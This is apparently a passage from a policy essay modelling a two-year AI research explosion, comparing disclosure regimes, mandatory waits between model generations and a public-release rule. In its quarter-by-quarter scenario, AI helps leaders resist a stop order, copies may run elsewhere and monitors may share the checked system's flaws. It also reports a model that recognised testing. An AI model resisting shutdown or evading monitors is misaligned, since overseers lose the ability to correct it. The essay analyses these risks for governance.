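The human review figure might be the most useful. If it fell from 60% to 5% in two reports, an official could tell that something important had happened without understanding any AI research. The test scores would help less, since the best models are close to full marks on some of the tests. Stix and colleagues propose that companies share such information with government agencies before they use a model internally. According to *Being Against Handoverism* by Mowshowitz, their organisation, Apollo Research, has since called for reports to government on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

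Some of these facts could help competitors or push them to race harder, especially the news that a company had moved many of its chips to internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. This would protect trade secrets well, but it would leave the public relying on officials who may not have the staff to read everything they receive.

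### The 24 months, quarter by quarter

We can see how much the method of reporting matters by following an imaginary company. Its AI takes over most of its research on the first day, and its efficiency grows as in the earlier example with an r of 1.25 and a first doubling of three months, so that the explosion ends in the 24th month. Consider three regimes:

- **Voluntary announcements.** The company publishes a report every six months, one month after the period it covers.
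- **Quarterly confidential reports.** The company sends a government agency a summary one month after each quarter.
- **Inspectors inside the company.** They see its internal records and tell the government what they find within two weeks.

We assume that the company tells the truth but volunteers nothing. We also assume that the government can order the company to stop if the evidence is convincing, although no law clearly grants that power today. The table shows how many times more efficient the company's systems are than the latest ones outsiders have heard about, on the day before a new report arrives.

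| Time since the start | Voluntary | Quarterly | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| 13 months | 14 times | 5 times | 1.3 times |
| 19 months | 137 times | 29 times | 1.8 times |

**In months 1 to 3,** efficiency doubles. Without inspectors, only people inside the company know. One of them might talk to a reporter, but the story would sound much like what AI researchers have been saying for years. If there are inspectors, they notice within weeks that AI agents are choosing most of the experiments, and they can prove it from the logs. People still understand the research well enough to take over from the AI agents again, so the government could stop the explosion with little disruption.

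In months 4 to 6, efficiency reaches 4.5 times its starting level. The agency gets its first confidential summary and learns that AI does most of the research, but it can't identify a trend from one report. Inspectors can see that the second doubling took about 12 days less than the first, though that might be chance. They have time to get a second opinion and test the company's safeguards. The public has been told nothing, and neither the public nor the agency could yet justify an order to stop.

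**Months 7 to 9.** The first public report and the second confidential summary arrive seven months after the start. Outside experts read about a strong unreleased model and argue over how much of the report is advertising. The agency can now compare two summaries, and it sends in a review team. If the team takes eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, it finishes in the tenth month. Inspectors could already support an order by showing that progress has sped up for three doublings in a row.

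**Months 10 to 12.** The agency can now prove what the AI is doing, and the government can still stop it with more than half of the time left. If the government relies on voluntary announcements, legislators might hold hearings and demand documents, but the company's lawyers could spend weeks negotiating which ones to provide. If the government has inspectors, it has known for most of a year, so a lack of information wouldn't explain a failure to act. By the end of the year, efficiency is 38 times its starting level.

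**Months 13 to 15.** Efficiency grew about ninefold in the second half of the year, compared with 4.5-fold in the first. If the company chose to publish these figures in its second public report, anyone can now see the acceleration. A new law would come too late, because SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, so the public can only press the government to use powers it already has. The agency and the inspectors have enough proof for an order, but stopping now means shutting down research that few people can follow.

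In months 16 to 18, efficiency grows tenfold. The agency's figures are badly out of date before anyone has read them. Inspectors know what is happening but can no longer check it themselves. They need AI to read the logs, and that AI may share the flaws of the system it is checking. They can still prove that people have lost track of the research, which might be the best reason to stop it. The government could cut power to the data centres, but it could not be sure that no copies of the system were running elsewhere.

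In **months 19 to 21**, the third public report describes systems a third as efficient as those by then in use. The AI may now be better than any government lawyer or security expert, and the company's leaders can use it to resist an order. The public and the agency know that something enormous is happening, but they can prove only what was true weeks or months earlier. The AI's own account of itself may be the best evidence inspectors have.

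The explosion ends in months 22 to 24. Any control outsiders still have depends on arrangements they made earlier, such as who can switch the system off and whether it was trained to allow it. Under all three regimes, people may learn the result from what the AI and its owners do next.

In this example, the inspectors have proof about seven months before the agency and almost a year before the public. But the inspectors help only if the company lets them see what matters and the government listens to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving quite that much access, partly to protect trade secrets.

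Quarterly reporting depends on companies taking the reports seriously. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy, and he doubts that any reporting rule could stop a determined company from gaming it. An agency might therefore receive every required summary, all of them truthful, and still lack the information it most needed.

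The voluntary regime also leaves the decision with a company that has competitors. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Under its safety rules, OpenAI might also relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections.

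### A wait before each model builds the next

People have more time to intervene if they learn of an explosion earlier or if it happens more slowly. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. His other four proposals were compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, permanent evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous training or internal use.

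The wait is like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, which lengthened the time between one round of fission and the next. This comparison fits better than Amodei's comparison to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons.

Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of AI, and so builds six in two years. If each generation also required a three-month wait, during which the company did nothing, each would take seven months, and the company would get through between three and four in two years. But the company would keep working during the wait, since it could carry on with the previous model, which it is already allowed to use.

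If each model does research twice as fast as the one before, the older model does as much research in a three-month wait as the new one would in a month and a half. The wait therefore sets the project back by a month and a half per generation instead of three months.

| Wait | Generations in two years if research stops | If research continues with the older model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 14 days | 5.4 | 5.7 |
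| 60 days | 4 | 4.8 |
| 90 days | 3.4 | 4.4 |

In this example there are five waits before the sixth model, and each adds a delay of half its length, so 14-day waits delay the sixth model by 35 days and 60-day waits delay it by 150. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results from AI Futures' much more detailed model, in which superintelligence arrives 37 days later with 14-day waits and 126 days later with 60-day waits. The close match is partly luck, since we chose the number of generations and the speed of each. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not.

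Lifland (2026) used the same model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait. He found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. His colleagues have suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

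A wait would have more effect if each model were a larger advance. If a new model did research ten times as fast as the old one, three months of work with the old model would take only nine days with the new one, so a three-month wait would set the company back by nearly three months. The rule would therefore slow sudden leaps the most, and these are the hardest for overseers to keep up with.

The rule would also need a definition of a new model. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements and claim that none of them was significant. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger another wait.

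Under the same design, the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, for each version. The auditor can't reconstruct the model from the hash but can later check whether the company is using the version it filed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies, such as needing a new model to stop one already doing damage. The company could keep training during the wait. A hash can't reveal a model the company never filed, so somebody would still have to inspect the data centre.

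Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Because the company's other research continues, Lifland's model suggests that the training delay will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

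Outsiders can't check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule also exempts research on safety and security. Much of that research, such as work on getting a model to follow complicated instructions, could also make the model more capable, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety or capability research.

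### Patel's release rule

Patel would add a condition to Amodei's rule. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been public for at least 90 days. He doesn't want companies to release everything they train, and he accepts that they need time to build protections against misuse.

His reason is that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to put in charge of building a better one. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data of the next model. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build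 its successor.

This is convincing when the danger comes from the model's own goals, but less so when it comes from users. A model with no harmful goals might still explain how to make a virus to someone who found the right way to ask. A few hundred vetted employees are unlikely to try that, but among hundreds of millions of customers somebody will. Such a model could be fairly safe inside the company and very dangerous outside it, so some problems of release don't arise in research.

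Another objection is that a public model is easier to steal. Others can distil it, and companies often run their models on other firms' computers, which gives thieves more places to look for the weights. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work during the wait. That would help, but rivals could still distil its other skills, including programming, and people might get past the refusals by repeatedly rephrasing their requests.

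Even so, Patel's release rule would give everyone three months to study each model before it helped to build the next, whereas a company could obey Amodei's 90-day wait in complete secrecy. In the imaginary company's first year, the public would learn what the AI could do by using it, without needing inspectors or waiting for a report. The rule would be easy to check for the models a company had announced, but people would still need a way to find out if it was secretly using a better one.

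The company might also try to satisfy the rule with a release in name only, by charging a huge price or limiting each customer to ten questions a day. Regulators could set a minimum number of users. If a model really was too dangerous for the public, they could instead allow thousands of vetted researchers to use it during the wait, much as Kokotajlo proposes. This would give up some of the publicity that Patel wants but avoid most of the misuse.

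### What fits into two years

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison fits legislatures, but some parts of government can move quickly.

| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| US regulators ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash (2019) | 3 days |
| METR examines Anthropic's records (2026) | 11 weeks |
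| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months |
| New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, from first talks to taking effect | 21 months |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 64 months |

The government would have ample time in two years to inspect the project and issue an emergency order, even if it knew nothing for the first nine months. But officials also have to be willing to act. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after its first crash, and they grounded it only after a second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

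The American government has already stopped one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, by using export controls in June 2026. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about AI risk, calls the ban badly run but welcomes it as proof that the government can act. Others in the same conversation worried that such improvised decisions looked selective and vengeful. Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping internal research, because they mainly restrict what goes abroad or to foreigners. Amodei wants a clear procedure for blocking a model so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Following a procedure would take time, but much less if Congress had written it in advance.

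An order could let the company keep operating but require it to use all of its chips to serve customers for a few months, one of the options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. IFP, an American think tank, suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, then moving a company's chips and staff to other work once it starts doing that research. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, because the company's own records show what each chip is doing.

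Such an order would be simpler in a local explosion than in a global one, because the government would have to stop only one company. But if the nearest rival was three months behind, the leader could stop for only three months before that rival caught up. The government could extend the order to other American companies, but if the next rival was in China, only an agreement with China would keep that rival from taking the lead during a longer pause.

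An agreement of that kind is much harder to fit into two years. New START took effect 21 months after talks began, even though the two countries had been inspecting each other's missiles for decades. If talks about AI took as long and began when the review team finished in the tenth month, a treaty would take effect about seven months after the explosion ended. Each side would also need a way to check that the other wasn't training AI in secret, and nobody has built one yet.

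Treaties can be faster if most of the work is already done. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests after less than two weeks of final talks. But they had been negotiating on and off for five years, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because a ban on those would have required inspections. An AI treaty without inspections would be quick to write but would do little about a secret project.

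Lifland believes that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead over China would last. He would pause AI research soon and use the time to seek an international deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes his group's year-by-year scenario, running to 2040, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Amodei relies much less on an agreement with China and opposes a general pause. If Lifland is right about how long safety work will take, even a perfectly timed emergency order would only postpone the problem.

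### If the explosion took six months

A six-month explosion would leave almost no time for anything but emergency orders. If the same sequence of doublings happened four times as fast, the first quarterly report would arrive four months after the start, when its figures were already out of date by a factor of nine. The second quarterly report and the first voluntary report would both arrive after the explosion had ended. An eleven-week review would take up more than 40% of the six months. Only inspectors already inside the company could tell the government in time, and they would have to do so in the first few weeks.

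A waiting period would make a larger difference. Suppose the company builds six generations in six months, each doing research twice as fast as the one before. With a 90-day wait, and the older models still at work, reaching the sixth generation would take a little over twelve months instead of six. In the two-year case, the same wait lengthens the explosion from 24 months to about 31.5. The added delay is similar in both cases, but it roughly doubles the time available in the faster one.

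That works only if the rule is in force when the explosion starts. Paul Christiano once argued that the world economy would give years of warning. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. A legislature that began work that month and moved as fast as California did on SB 53 would have a law in force just as the twelve months ran out.
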